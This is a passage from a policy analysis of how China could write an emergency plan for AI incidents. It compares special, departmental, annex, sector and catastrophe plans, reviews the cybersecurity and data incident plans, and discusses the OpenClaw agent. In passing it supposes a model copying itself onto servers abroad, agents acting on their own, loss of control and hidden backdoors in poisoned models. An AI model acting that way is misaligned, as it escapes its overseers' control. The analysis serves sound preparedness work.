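- assigns command and duties sensibly, with suitable response levels and practical measures
- has the agreement of those consulted.

Reviewers may also check other matters that they consider necessary.

Legality could be a difficult test for an AI plan to pass. A plan can set out who uses an existing power and when, but it is poorly suited to creating new powers. If a draft let an official order a developer to withdraw a model, reviewers would look for a law or regulation that allows such an order. Gaps in the law might delay the plan or leave it dependent on the developer's cooperation.

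The Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) has added to its drafting list a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for AI agent applications. Once it takes effect, an AI plan would have to be consistent with it, and reviewers would have less reason to insist on the non-binding TC260 Guide.

Agreement may be the hardest condition to meet. Article 24 requires reviewers to check whether opinions agree, but does not specify what happens if they don't. CAC, MIIT and the security ministries could each have a reasonable claim to lead the response to some AI emergencies. A strong objection from one of them could hold up the draft until a more senior body settled the dispute.

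### Special plans and departmental plans

Article 25 sends special and departmental plans to different bodies for approval.

| | National special plan | National departmental plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | The lead department | The department concerned |
| MEM's role before approval | Coordinates the draft with other plans | Article 25 requires no such step |
| Who approves it | The State Council | The department, at its own meeting |
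| Who issues it | The State Council's General Office or an emergency command body | The department, jointly with others if their duties are involved |
| Extra step | None | The General Office may forward it if necessary |

The 2024 revision added MEM's coordination check. In its interview, the ministry said the arrangement combines its own overview of the system with the specialist knowledge of other departments. For example, MEM would have to check whether an attack by an AI agent would trigger both the AI special plan and an existing cybersecurity plan, and whether the two would put different people in charge. Article 25 requires the lead department to go through MEM first but leaves the decision to the State Council, so MEM has no veto.

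Shanghai's notice requires city departments to attach the emergency bureau's written opinion when they send a special plan to the city government. The national rules don't mention a written opinion, though the State Council could easily ask for one.

A department can adopt its own plan without this coordination step or State Council approval, so the departmental route should be quicker. But the plan would have less authority over other ministries. Issuing it jointly with other departments would help with this, if they agree to sign. Forwarding by the General Office would show that the plan has higher-level support, although the Measures do not say that forwarding turns a departmental plan into a special one. The best route for AI depends largely on how many ministries the plan has to direct.

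Catastrophe plans cover extreme events of low probability. Article 25 lets either the government or one of its departments approve them. A catastrophe plan for AI might therefore not need the State Council's approval, even though it could cover worse events than an ordinary special plan.

Adding AI to the national overall plan as a named type of emergency would be a bigger step than issuing a special or departmental plan, because the overall plan also needs the approval of the Party's Central Committee. With a special or departmental plan, the government could deal with AI without revising the overall plan.

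### Filing, publication and secrecy

Within 20 working days of issuing a plan, the approving body must file the final text, an electronic copy and the explanatory note, and send copies to the departments concerned. National departments file their plans with the State Council by sending them directly to MEM, and copy in other relevant departments. According to MEM's interview, this filing system draws on the way government bodies file regulations with justice departments. Article 26 has no separate filing rule for national special plans, presumably because the State Council has already approved them.

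MEM might not see the final text of a departmental AI plan until it was filed. MEM could then point out a conflict with another plan, but Article 26 gives it no express power to cancel or return the AI plan. A ministry that wanted its AI plan to work with other plans would do better to consult MEM while drafting.

Article 28 gives government bodies the same 20 working days to publish their plans. If they follow the rule, any ordinary national AI plan they issued before about 6 November 2026 should have been public by 4 December. An unpublished plan is therefore less likely to exist, unless it is secret.

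Under Article 41, plans that need to be kept secret follow separate rules. If drafters want to publish a short version of a plan, Article 23 requires them to submit it for approval with the full text, so the same body decides on both. The Measures do not list what a short version must contain.

Officials would have some good reasons to keep parts of an AI plan secret. It might describe weaknesses in important networks, or methods for detecting an attack or isolating a model, which an attacker could learn to avoid. But developers can't prepare for duties they don't know about. A useful short version would include the severity levels, reporting deadlines, contact points and names of the bodies that can give orders, and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The drafters could share the confidential parts with the companies that have to carry them out.

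## What do the existing cybersecurity and data plans cover?

Three published plans cover the digital emergencies closest to AI. They are the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan of 2017, MIIT's plan for public internet emergencies from the same year, and MIIT's 2024 trial plan for data security incidents. All three can apply to an AI incident that damages networks or data. They are much less useful when a model causes other kinds of harm, or when a developer finds a danger in testing before it causes harm.

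### The national cybersecurity plan of 2017

The Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs drew up and released the national plan, according to China Daily's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). That office is CAC under its Party name, and the leading group is now a commission. The plan therefore came from a Party body, whereas under the 2024 Measures the State Council approves national special plans.

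Governments at every level received the plan in early January 2017, but CAC did not put it on its website until 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly* by USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. The plan implements the Cybersecurity Law's requirement for an emergency response mechanism, and that law took effect on 1 June, nearly four weeks before companies could read the plan. The 2024 Measures require publication within 20 working days, which should prevent such a long delay for ordinary government plans, but they may not bind a Party office.

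The plan defines a cybersecurity incident as an event in which human action, a defect or fault in hardware or software, or a natural disaster harms networks, information systems or the data in them and negatively affects society. Local bodies, including Cangxi county in Sichuan (苍溪县, 2023) and the China University of Mining and Technology (中国矿业大学), have copied this definition into their own plans.

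The definition of a cybersecurity incident includes six named types: malicious programs, network attacks, destruction of information, harmful content, equipment failure and disasters. The national plan, like Cangxi's, classifies harmful content as a cybersecurity incident but leaves the response to a separate special plan.

An incident belongs in the top grade if it disables important information systems over a wide area, or if the loss of sensitive state information seriously threatens national security and social stability. Digital Watch's *China introduces emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents* gives a similar account. The lower grades use milder versions of the same tests. The plan sets no numerical thresholds, so officials have to judge how serious the damage is.

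At Level I, CAC's emergency office runs the response through a national headquarters. Provinces and ministries decide how to respond at Level II, and affected places and departments follow their own plans at Levels III and IV. An organisation that suffers an incident must start its own emergency plan immediately, deal with the damage and report the incident. Provinces and ministries must hold at least one exercise a year, and CAC is supposed to assess the plan annually.

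The plan also requires departments to open international communication channels when a cross-border threat appears suddenly, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2017). Departments would need these channels if an AI agent spread through servers in several countries, although the plan was written for more familiar kinds of cyberattack.

### MIIT's plan for the public internet

MIIT's 2017 plan is a departmental plan for the ministry's own sector. It covers telecoms carriers, domain name bodies and internet companies, including those that run industrial internet platforms, according to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public would probably count as an internet company. The plan deals with network outages, system breakdowns, data leaks and virus infections caused by attacks, intrusions,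 malicious programs and the like.

*MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, by the law firm CMS, dates the plan to 14 November 2017 and describes it as a further step in carrying out the Cybersecurity Law and CAC's national plan. USITO gives the date as 23 November, possibly when the ministry made the plan public.

This plan has more concrete triggers than the national one. An emergency is particularly major if large numbers of people across the country lose internet access, if the system for .cn addresses slows sharply, if a virus spreads nationwide, or if more than 100 million users' information leaks. For the three lower grades, the leak thresholds are 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 users, and the outage areas are several provinces, one province and one city.

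MIIT's leading group for cybersecurity commands the response at Level I, under CAC's coordination. The ministry's emergency office commands at Level II, and provincial communications regulators handle the lower levels. Companies must monitor their own systems, report an emergency at once and begin responding to it. Carriers, domain name bodies and large internet companies must hold an exercise every year and report on it to the regulator.

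### MIIT's trial plan for data incidents

MIIT's 工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行） (工业和信息化部, 2024) is the newest and most detailed of the three plans. The ministry consulted on a draft before issuing the plan in late October 2024, and it took effect on 1 November. *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Contingency Plan for Data Security Incidents* (Mok, 2024) dates the issue to 29 October, while *PRC Issues Emergency Response Plan for Data Security Incidents for Trial Implementation* (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2024) dates it to 31 October.

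Under the plan, a data security incident is one in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or unlawfully obtained or used, and this harms national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights. The plan applies to "data processors" in industry and information technology. MIIT's data security measures include software and IT service companies in this group, so the plan would cover most AI developers in China.

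An incident reaches a grade if it meets any one of that grade's tests. The table gives those with numbers.

| Grade and response | Direct economic loss | People whose personal information is involved | Serious telecoms outage | Who starts or runs the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major, Level I | 1 billion yuan or more | 100 million or more, or 10 million for sensitive information | Over 24 hours | MIIT's data security body, after a national decision or approval by the ministry's leading group |
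| Major, Level II | 100 million to 1 billion yuan | 10 million to 100 million, or 1 million to 10 million for sensitive information | Over 12 hours | MIIT's data security body |
| Relatively large, Level III | 50 million to 100 million yuan | 1 million to 10 million, or 100,000 to 1 million for sensitive information | Over 8 hours | The local regulator |
| General, Level IV | Under 50 million yuan | Under 1 million, or under 100,000 for sensitive information | Under 8 hours | The company |

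Other tests cover factory stoppages, radio interference and threats to national security. Each grade ends with a clause for other incidents that cause, or could cause, comparable harm. Officials can therefore respond before the full damage is known, as long as the event meets the plan's definition.

If a chatbot leaks the personal information of 20 million people, the company makes a first assessment of the leak's severity and reports at once to the local regulator. If the regulator agrees that the leak looks major, it has 10 minutes to telephone MIIT's data security body and 30 minutes to send a written report. That body starts a Level II response. It must telephone the ministry's leading group within 20 minutes of learning of the leak and send a written report within 40.

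Meanwhile the company restores or traces the data and keeps evidence. The executive in charge of data security leads the work. In a Level I response, the company's legal representative or chief executive would have to set up and lead a special team. MIIT's data security body may also consider an on-site inspection, depending on how serious the incident is and how well the company is handling it.

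After the response ends, the company has five working days to report on the causes, losses and lessons. The report form forbids publication without permission, so other developers may never learn what went wrong. The plan directs regulators to issue public warnings when an incident involves the public, but these warnings don't have to explain how the failure happened.

The initial report form has fields for the affected system, its network address, and the type and amount of data. It has no fields for an AI model's version, the tools the model could use, or whether copies were still running, though a developer could add these details under the cause or the proposed response.

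This plan requires regulators to hold regular exercises. Companies must take part and hold their own, but the plan sets no minimum frequency, unlike MIIT's 2017 plan. Companies that handle "important" or "core" data (China's two protected classes) must hold more intensive exercises and assess their data risks at least once a year. Regulators can use their existing legal powers to summon or penalise a company that doesn't follow the plan.

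### The three plans compared

| | National cybersecurity plan, 2017 | MIIT public internet plan, 2017 | MIIT data plan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC, in its role as a Party office | MIIT | MIIT, as a trial plan |
| Route | Sent to governments in January, published in June | Ministry plan under the law and the national plan | Consultation draft, then ministry plan |
| What it covers | Harm to networks, systems or their data | Outages, breakdowns, leaks and viruses | Altered, destroyed, leaked or misused data |
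| Top-level trigger | Widespread failure of important systems, or loss of sensitive state data | Nationwide disruption, or a leak affecting over 100 million users | Any of several tests, including a loss of 1 billion yuan |
| Top-level command | National headquarters under CAC | MIIT's leading group | MIIT's data security body, under the leading group |
| Main company duties | Respond and report | Monitor, respond and report | Write a plan, monitor, respond, report and review |
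| Exercises | Yearly for provinces and ministries | Yearly for carriers, domain name bodies and large internet companies | Regular for regulators, no set interval for companies |
| Review of the plan | Yearly in principle | Yearly in principle | Yearly in principle |

No public replacement for any of the three plans is known as of early December 2026. China Justice Observer, a legal database, lists MIIT's 2017 plan as valid, but the entry is undated, so the plan may have changed since. A revision of the national cybersecurity plan may be in preparation. In its March 2026 notice, Shanghai's emergency bureau told city departments to adjust their schedules as revisions of national plans progressed, but it did not say which plans.

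The two MIIT plans overlap. For example, a hacker who stole 100 million users' details from a chatbot company could trigger the top level of both. This overlap probably matters little, because the same leading group would be in charge either way. An overlap with the national plan would be harder to manage, since CAC might set up a headquarters while MIIT was already directing the company.

### AI events that fit the existing plans

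The 2017 plans most clearly cover intrusions. If hackers break into a developer's servers, the plans apply just as they would if the victim were a bank or an online shop. They should also apply when an AI agent breaks in, because the victim still suffers an intrusion and neither plan requires officials to identify a human attacker before they respond.

The existing plans cover data leaks just as well, and the 2024 plan sets exact thresholds for them. Chatbot conversations may contain medical or financial details, which often count as sensitive personal information. A leak of such information can reach a given grade with a tenth as many people affected as a leak of other personal information.

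Poisoning a model's training data or altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as tampering with data because China's Data Security Law defines data broadly enough to include both. But the 2024 plan grades incidents by their consequences, which may be invisible at first. A hidden backdoor could remain in a widely used model for months without stopping a factory or exposing anyone's personal information. Officials could use the clause on possible harm, but they would need a way to estimate that harm.

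Theft of model weights raises a similar problem. It clearly involves unlawful acquisition of data, and training a leading model can cost well over 1 billion yuan. But the developer keeps its own copy, so the direct loss could be small or hard to calculate. Officials could instead treat the theft as a threat to national security, especially if they had already classified the weights as important data.

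These plans give little detail on how the authorities would respond to unlawful output. If a chatbot spread false rumours or banned material on a large scale, the authorities could call it a content incident, but the national plan leaves the response to another plan, which does not seem to be public. Developers can learn from other rules what their services must not produce, but they cannot learn who would command the response to a large failure.

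### AI events that the plans miss

An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked, for example by misinterpreting an instruction and deleting a hospital's records. The national plan could cover this, because it includes software defects and damage to data. MIIT's public internet plan fits less well, since its examples of causes are attacks, intrusions and malicious programs. Officials could stretch the phrase "and similar causes" to include an agent's error, but such an error is not much like the listed examples.

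CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, define an incident slightly more broadly. As a CAC official explained in a published interview, the definition also counts harm to "business applications" (业务应用), so a failing AI service fits it more easily. But the reporting rules don't change who commands under the 2017 plan.

The plans also fit poorly when a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, because every network and database keeps working. Under these plans, CAC or MIIT would have no clear reason to act when the developer first noticed the conversation and might still be able to prevent the attack.

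A dangerous capability found in testing is even less likely to trigger the plans. Suppose a developer learns, before any incident has occurred, that an unreleased model can break into well-defended systems without help. The 2024 plan requires companies to report at once if they think a relatively large or worse data incident may happen, and a cautious developer could argue that such a model creates that risk. But the plan has no criteria for model capabilities, so another developer could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report. The argument for reporting would be weaker still for a model that could help make biological weapons.

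People who download publicly released weights under an open licence have obtained them lawfully, so the release is not a leak. If the developer later discovers that users can easily remove the model's safeguards, it can take down its own copy but not those on other people's machines. The data plan's main technical measures, restoring data and tracing what happened to it, would not remove those copies. Hosting sites and cloud companies, probably in several countries, would need to find and block them.

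These gaps need different solutions. CAC could cover an agent's accidental damage to data by revising the cybersecurity plan or issuing guidance on how to apply it. To cover capabilities found in testing, a plan would need a trigger that doesn't depend on damage. Responding to dangerous outputs or released weights may require bodies that neither CAC nor MIIT normally directs.

### The response to OpenClaw

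The Chinese authorities had an early test with a real AI agent in OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on a user's own computer and can handle files, email and other programs there. As it spread in China in early 2026, warnings came from CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates the technical response to network emergencies, and from MIIT's vulnerability database.

The database's warning concerned copies of the agent with unsafe settings, which attackers could exploit to break in or steal data. CNCERT also warned of mistakes by the agent itself, such as misreading an instruction and deleting email or important business data. The authorities restricted the agent's use in state bodies, and an industry alliance published guidance on using it. Officials therefore considered harm from an agent that nobody had attacked, but the existing plans cover such harm less clearly than they cover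 intrusions.

There is no public record of anyone activating an emergency plan over OpenClaw. The authorities appear to have relied on warnings, restrictions and advice. A plan may still have been used without the public knowing, because the data plan doesn't require officials to announce a response, and a company can handle a Level IV incident by itself.

The warnings also differed from formal alerts under the emergency plans. An alert under MIIT's data plan has a colour, a start time and a deadline for action, and regulators must follow set steps, such as collecting information from the companies concerned. A vulnerability notice mainly describes the problem and how users can protect themselves. MIIT can monitor threats without activating an emergency plan, because its August 2017 measures on internet threats cover hazards that might harm the public as well as incidents that already have.

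Warnings were a sensible first step because most of the danger came from how individual users set up the agent, and those users could change the settings or uninstall it. No publicly known OpenClaw incident in China came close to the top thresholds in MIIT's plans. A full emergency response would have been excessive unless officials had evidence of much greater harm.

The case still shows a weakness in the data plan's thresholds. The plan has no rule for adding together incidents with a common cause, although officials could use its general clause on other serious harm. Its duties fall on the organisation that handles the data, and for OpenClaw that could be any of thousands of users. If 1,000 small companies each lost data on 5,000 people because of the same flaw, each would have a Level IV incident and could deal with it alone. A single leak affecting the same 5 million people would be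 a Level III incident under the local regulator.

The authorities responded similarly to an ordinary software flaw that autumn. Technical details of a serious vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked before the official patch was ready. CNCERT's vulnerability platform and MIIT's database both issued risk notices, according to the Ministry of State Security (国家安全部, 2026). Some governments abroad took websites offline as a precaution. The ministry advised Chinese organisations to install the patch, watch for unusual traffic and report problems. In its account, the ministry did not mention any emergency response level in China.

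If thousands of agents began attacking other systems on their own, warning each owner to check the settings would be too slow. MIIT could treat a large outbreak like a fast-spreading computer virus and start a Level I or II response under its 2017 plan. It would then need cloud companies and network operators to isolate the agents, including those whose owners had noticed nothing wrong.

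## Should an AI plan be a special plan, a departmental plan or part of an existing one?

The rules on emergency plans favour a national special plan for severe AI emergencies and a departmental plan for smaller incidents at AI services. This is an inference, since no Chinese authority is known to have chosen a level for an AI plan. In the short term, adding an AI annex to the national cybersecurity plan would be quicker and might be enough for most incidents.

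China has five main options:

- a national special plan, which the State Council would approve
- a departmental plan, which CAC or MIIT would issue alone or together
- a chapter or annex on AI in a revised national cybersecurity plan
- AI clauses in the plans of separate sectors, such as finance, transport and health
- a catastrophe plan (巨灾应急预案) for extreme AI events.

The table compares the options on five tests. The last comes from section 5.2 of the 2025 National Plan, which requires plans to fit together without overlapping or contradicting each other.

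| Option | Departments it can direct | Who commands | Speed of adoption and change | Power over companies | Risk of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National special plan | As many as necessary | A national command body with the State Council's authority | Slowest | Strongest, through that body's orders | Moderate, mainly with the cybersecurity plan |
| Departmental plan | One, or several if they sign it | The issuing department, in its own field | Fast, but slower if joint | Limited to the department's existing legal powers | Moderate, mainly with MIIT's two plans |
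| Annex to the cybersecurity plan | Those with duties under that plan | CAC's existing national headquarters | Fairly fast if a revision is under way | Good for network operators, doubtful for others | Low |
| Clauses in sector plans | One sector's at a time | Each sector's regulator | Fast for one sector, slow for all | Good for banks or hospitals, weak for AI developers | Low, but sectors may contradict each other |
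| Catastrophe plan | Those in one department's field or one very large city | The department or city | Probably fast | Depends on who approves it | High unless it covers only extreme events |

### The test in Article 9

Under Article 9 of the 2024 Measures, the main difference between a special plan and a departmental one is whether the work involves several departments.

A severe AI emergency would almost certainly meet the test for a special plan. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, health officials would treat patients and trace the outbreak while the police looked for the culprit, and CAC or MIIT would deal with the developer. If a model copied itself onto servers abroad, the Foreign Ministry would also be involved. Chinese ministries have equal rank and can't normally give each other orders, so they would need a plan with the State Council's authority.

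However, the number of departments involved doesn't determine which type of plan is needed. MIIT's 2017 plan for the public internet is a departmental plan, but CMS describes an office under CAC and MIIT that coordinates sector regulators and local authorities. A joint plan works well enough when departments already cooperate and agree on who does what, but a special plan becomes necessary when one department must direct others that might refuse.

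Many service incidents are much narrower. A chatbot might leak customer data, or a bad update might take one company's AI service offline for a day. The regulator already knows the company, and few other bodies need to act. CAC or MIIT could write a plan for these incidents and revise it as the technology changed, without going to the State Council each time.

The 2025 National Plan gives another reason to use a special plan for the worst events, because Section 2.1 leaves the specific duties of central bodies to the relevant national special plans. Under the Emergency Response Law, State Council departments base their plans on their own duties and on the State Council's plans. A departmental AI plan could come first, but higher-level plans would then do little to settle what other ministries must do.

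Special plans are slower to change, which matters because AI develops quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite Xue, Jia and Zhao, Chinese scholars of "agile governance", who argue that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in how well they can respond to rapid technological change. Under Article 36 of the Measures, a revision that affects command, procedures, main measures or severity grades must go through the full approval process, but drafters can simplify the process for other changes. Technical steps can also go in working handbooks. A special plan would therefore not need a full revision every time a developer released a new model, as long as its severity grades didn't depend on particular products.

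### Who can give orders to a company

Since none of the five options would create new legal powers over an AI company, the important question is which body gives the order.

Under Article 19 of the Emergency Response Law, the State Council can set up a national command body for a particularly major emergency. Article 20 gives that body's orders the same force as the State Council's own, and makes the State Council legally responsible for them. Article 73 allows the government in charge to restrict the use of equipment and facilities and to suspend business activities that could increase the harm. These powers probably cover suspending an AI service, although the article doesn't mention software.

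A ministry acting under its own departmental plan has to use the laws it already enforces, because the plan doesn't give it these powers. But Article 17 allows a law or an administrative regulation to put a State Council department in charge of an emergency, with local governments in support. If the legislature or the State Council did this for AI, a departmental plan would become much stronger.

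The law is also written for emergencies that happen in a particular place. Article 78 requires organisations in that place to obey the government's orders, and Article 98 penalises those that defy the local authorities. If a developer in Hangzhou runs an agent that fails in hospitals in Sichuan, the hospitals are clearly at the site of the emergency, but the developer may not be. Officials could argue that the accident also happened in Hangzhou, or the national command body could send its order through the government there. Any type of AI plan could settle this beforehand, though a special plan could settle it with more authority.

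You Zhibin, of the Central Party School's emergency management training centre, argues in *中国应急预案体系的建设方向探讨* (游志斌, 2024) that the Zhengzhou rainstorm and Covid-19 showed an urgent need for emergency plans to regulate command properly. He recommends making unified command a guiding principle of the whole plan system and developing plans and command headquarters together.

You's argument isn't about AI, but it counts against scattering AI clauses across sector plans, because each sector would keep its own commander. It also counts against a special plan that creates an AI headquarters beside the existing cybersecurity one without explaining which takes over. An AI plan could meet his standard by building on CAC's headquarters and adding health, finance and other bodies when an event requires them.

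### Which department should lead?

CAC is the most likely lead department because it already coordinates the response to digital incidents and treats AI as part of that work. At a press conference in September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented five kinds of AI security risk, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

Other bodies could also claim responsibility for such a plan. MIIT oversees the telecoms carriers and much of the industry that would have to cut off a dangerous system. The Ministry of Public Security investigates crimes, and its cyber bureau organised inspections of registered AI models and services around the country in 2026. According to 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the bureau found that most operators still put their protective resources into stopping models from producing improper content and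 lacked verifiable control over what happened to outputs and data.

MEM has the broadest view of emergencies, but its operational work is mainly in workplace accidents and natural disasters. It would be better placed to check that an AI plan fits with other plans than to decide how to contain a model. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that caused an outbreak, the National Health Commission should probably lead the medical response, even if CAC led the response to the model itself. A good special plan would allow the lead agency to change with the kind of harm.

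### CAC's two names

CAC's position complicates the approval of any plan it leads. It is one institution with two names, the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and the state internet information office, and its website carries both.

The 2024 Measures describe a government process and don't cover cases where the natural lead is a Party office. The 2025 National Plan also includes the plans of Party committees and their departments in the national system (section 1.4), and it assigns the three types of digital incident to CAC under its Party name (section 2.1).

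CAC issued the national cybersecurity plan in 2017 as the Party office, and the 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents under its state name. The Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, requires the national internet authority to coordinate with other departments and write emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents. Because the Measures apply only where laws don't provide otherwise, CAC has a good basis for issuing a cybersecurity plan by itself. That basis would be much weaker for an AI plan that also covered disease outbreaks or faulty medical advice.

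CAC could take one of three routes:

- It could draft a special plan under its state name and send it to the State Council. This fits the Measures best and gives the clearest legal basis for orders to companies.
- It could issue the plan as a Party office, as in 2017. This might be quicker, and officials would take the plan seriously, but the legal basis for directing companies outside the digital sector would be less clear.
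- The Party's Central Committee and the State Council could approve the plan jointly, as they did the overall plan. This would settle any doubt about authority within the state, but the Measures don't provide for it in the case of a special plan, and it would probably take longest.

For officials, the difference may be small, because a ministry is unlikely to ignore the Party's cyberspace commission. A company ordered to shut down its main product would care more about which body was legally responsible. The State Council could avoid most of the difficulty by approving the plan and setting up the command body, with CAC running that body's daily work. Section 2.1 of the National Plan already gives central Party and state departments this coordinating role in their own fields.

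### Example: an agent fails in banks and hospitals

Suppose thousands of organisations use the same AI agent for routine paperwork. A faulty update causes it to delete patient records in hospitals and send duplicate payments from banks. By noon, four provinces have serious problems.

Under every option, the hospitals and banks would first have to limit the damage and report it to the county government. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) advises that companies must usually also inform the police, the internet regulator and their own sector's regulator, depending on the incident. The first report of a serious cybersecurity incident is due within four hours, though the limit may be one hour in finance. Several authorities could therefore know about parts of the incident before anyone noticed that the same agent was responsible.

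Because the damage crosses provincial borders, the provinces could respond jointly, or the State Council could take charge as the government above them all. The choice of plan would affect the rest of the response.

Under **a special plan**, the State Council would set up the national command body described in the plan, with CAC probably coordinating. That body could order the developer to stop the agent while health officials kept hospitals running on paper and financial regulators dealt with the payments, all acting on the State Council's authority. If hospitals needed the agent to stay on for another hour so they could copy patient lists, but banks wanted it off at once, the command body could decide.

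Under **a departmental plan**, CAC or MIIT would lead on its own authority. The lead agency could work with the developer and issue warnings, but it couldn't settle the dispute between hospitals and banks unless their regulators agreed. A joint plan would help only if those regulators had signed it, so an AI plan issued by CAC and MIIT alone wouldn't solve the problem.

With **an annex to the cybersecurity plan**, CAC could use its existing headquarters. The event would fit the plan's definition, since a software fault has damaged data. This response would probably be the fastest, because the staff and reporting lines already exist. But if the agent left the records intact and gave nurses the wrong doses, the event might fall outside the plan, so the annex would have to cover harm from a system that is still running normally.

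If AI appeared only in **sector plans**, health officials would lead the response in hospitals and financial regulators in banks, each under their own powers. Nobody would clearly be responsible for dealing with the developer. One regulator might tell it to restore the previous version immediately while another told it to change nothing until investigators had copied the evidence.

A catastrophe plan probably wouldn't apply, because the damage is serious but not extreme. One might be more useful if the country's whole payments system stopped for a week, but by then the State Council would have to be in charge anyway.

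Without an AI plan, China would most likely respond today under the cybersecurity plan, with CAC coordinating and the State Council stepping in if the ministries disagreed. That might work well, but it would depend on someone identifying the common cause quickly and on the regulators cooperating before they were ordered to.

### Using plans that already exist

The example shows why an annex is the strongest alternative to a separate plan. Without needing a new headquarters, CAC could define AI incidents, add questions about models and agents to the reporting form, and bring cloud companies and hospital authorities into exercises. It could add the annex during the current national round of revisions, if that round includes its plan.

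An annex shouldn't define "cybersecurity" too broadly, though. If CAC's cybersecurity plan covered a biological attack just because the attacker had used a chatbot, it would overlap with the plans for epidemics and terrorism. CAC could limit the annex to the digital part of such an event, such as finding the attacker's account and stopping the model from giving more help.

Sector plans are better for keeping services going. A hospital regulator knows which patients are at risk when a system fails, and a transport regulator knows which trains can run without it. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the security of AI applications shows that these sectors already work with technical experts. Its drafters included information centres for health, transport and education, MEM's big data centre, and two of the largest state banks. Such a group could write a common clause on AI failures for every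 sector to adopt.

The clause's effect would depend on which plan it was added to. For example, the cybersecurity plan of Chongqing's local financial regulator (重庆市地方金融监督管理局) covers incidents that disrupt the regulator's own work. An AI clause there would help protect the regulator's computers but wouldn't organise a response at the city's banks.

### Would a catastrophe plan be enough?

At first sight, a catastrophe plan seems the best fit for the worst AI scenarios. Such plans exist for unlikely events, so drafters wouldn't have to argue that an AI disaster is probable.

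However, Article 14 of the 2024 Measures restricts its use to coordinating the response within one department's sector or one very large city. CAC could use it to prepare for the loss of several major networks, and MIIT for a long failure of data centres, but neither could use it to take command of hospitals, police and banks.

A department that approved its own catastrophe plan would save time but would have no more authority over other ministries than an ordinary departmental plan gives it. State Council approval would give the plan more authority, but much of the time saved would be lost.

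A catastrophe plan would work better as a supplement. It could cover questions that an ordinary plan might leave out, such as how officials would communicate if they couldn't trust the network, or which AI services they would give up to keep hospitals supplied with computing power. The Emergency Response Law also limits what any emergency plan can do. If ordinary measures can't control a particularly major emergency, Article 103 leaves it to the legislature's Standing Committee or the State Council to decide on a state of emergency under the Constitution and other laws.

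### The case against a separate plan

China already has a very large number of emergency plans, many on the same subjects. Northwest A&F University adopted a new cybersecurity plan in March 2026, based partly on one for the whole education system. Chongqing's archives bureau (重庆市档案局（馆）) also has a cybersecurity plan, which has its team take orders from the city's cybersecurity command when necessary.

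Adding layers of plans can cause confusion, because the same level may mean different things in different plans. The university has three severity levels, and its Level I includes a loss of internet access for many users across the campus. In the national cybersecurity plan, Level I is for widespread failures of important systems. Staff who reported "a Level I incident" without naming the plan could badly mislead the person taking the call. If every office also had to write an AI plan, most of the new plans would probably be copies that nobody used.

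This is a good reason not to require AI plans at every level, but a weaker objection to one national plan that replaces unclear arrangements between ministries.

Critics could also argue that AI is a cause of emergencies rather than a type of emergency. If an AI system crashes a train, passengers need the same rescue teams as after a brake failure. This overlap with existing plans will grow as AI spreads. In November 2026, CAC's website carried a state television report on plans to use AI in mining, work at height and disaster relief, and to continue building trial centres in energy, transport and medicine. An AI plan that tried to cover every accident in those fields would duplicate most of the emergency plan system.

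But some of the work depends on the cause. If a model is at fault, somebody has to find out whether other trains use it, make the developer stop the model, and check that a repaired version is safe. The national plan for large-scale power cuts deals with a comparable problem. A power cut can disrupt hospitals, transport and water supply, but the plan has a separate command for restoring electricity. An AI plan could likewise concentrate on the model and leave rescue to the sector plans.

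The lack of severe cases is a harder objection to answer. OpenClaw caused much smaller problems than a national plan would have to deal with, and Zhang and colleagues say that its unintended actions fell short of a catastrophic loss of control. If the State Council set thresholds now, it might choose the wrong ones, and correcting them could be slow.

At a meeting in London in April 2026, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they also warned about the spread of technology for biological misuse. The cyberattack warning supports improving the existing cybersecurity plan as much as writing a new one, but the biological warning gives more support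 to a separate plan.

The police bureau's 2026 inspections offer another reason for restraint. The bureau told operators to pay as much attention to ordinary software flaws as to those specific to AI, and not to use AI's special nature to hide overdue security work. Regulators could make the same mistake by writing an ambitious AI plan while companies neglect passwords, backups and access controls.

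### The case for a separate plan

The best counterargument comes from Australia, where the government intends to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The Strategist argues that officials who treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident may be unsure who leads, call in the wrong people, misunderstand the problem and follow the wrong instructions. It would still keep Australia's existing mechanism for bringing agencies and companies together.

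Part of this argument applies to China. CAC's usual partners may know how to trace a hacker but not how to test whether a model can give useful help with a pathogen. For that they would need biologists and hospital staff they might never have met. But China's cybersecurity plan covers software faults as well as attacks, and CAC regulates generative AI. Existing arrangements would therefore work better for some AI failures than the Australian comparison suggests.

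The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology makes a similar point about everyday management in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026). It says that AI risks take more complex and varied forms than traditional network and data risks, that testing is harder, that defences are still at an exploratory stage, and that older management methods don't adapt well. The report is mainly for industry and doesn't call for a special plan, but its findings suggest that an annex would need more than a few new definitions.

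Chinese research on AI and emergencies offers little direct guidance on which type of plan to choose. In *Current status and development outlook of artificial intelligence safety and emergency* (2026), Zhang and Li treat AI mainly as a tool for spotting hazards, monitoring disasters and helping commanders make decisions. They are more concerned with poor data and a shortage of trained people than with emergencies that AI itself might cause.

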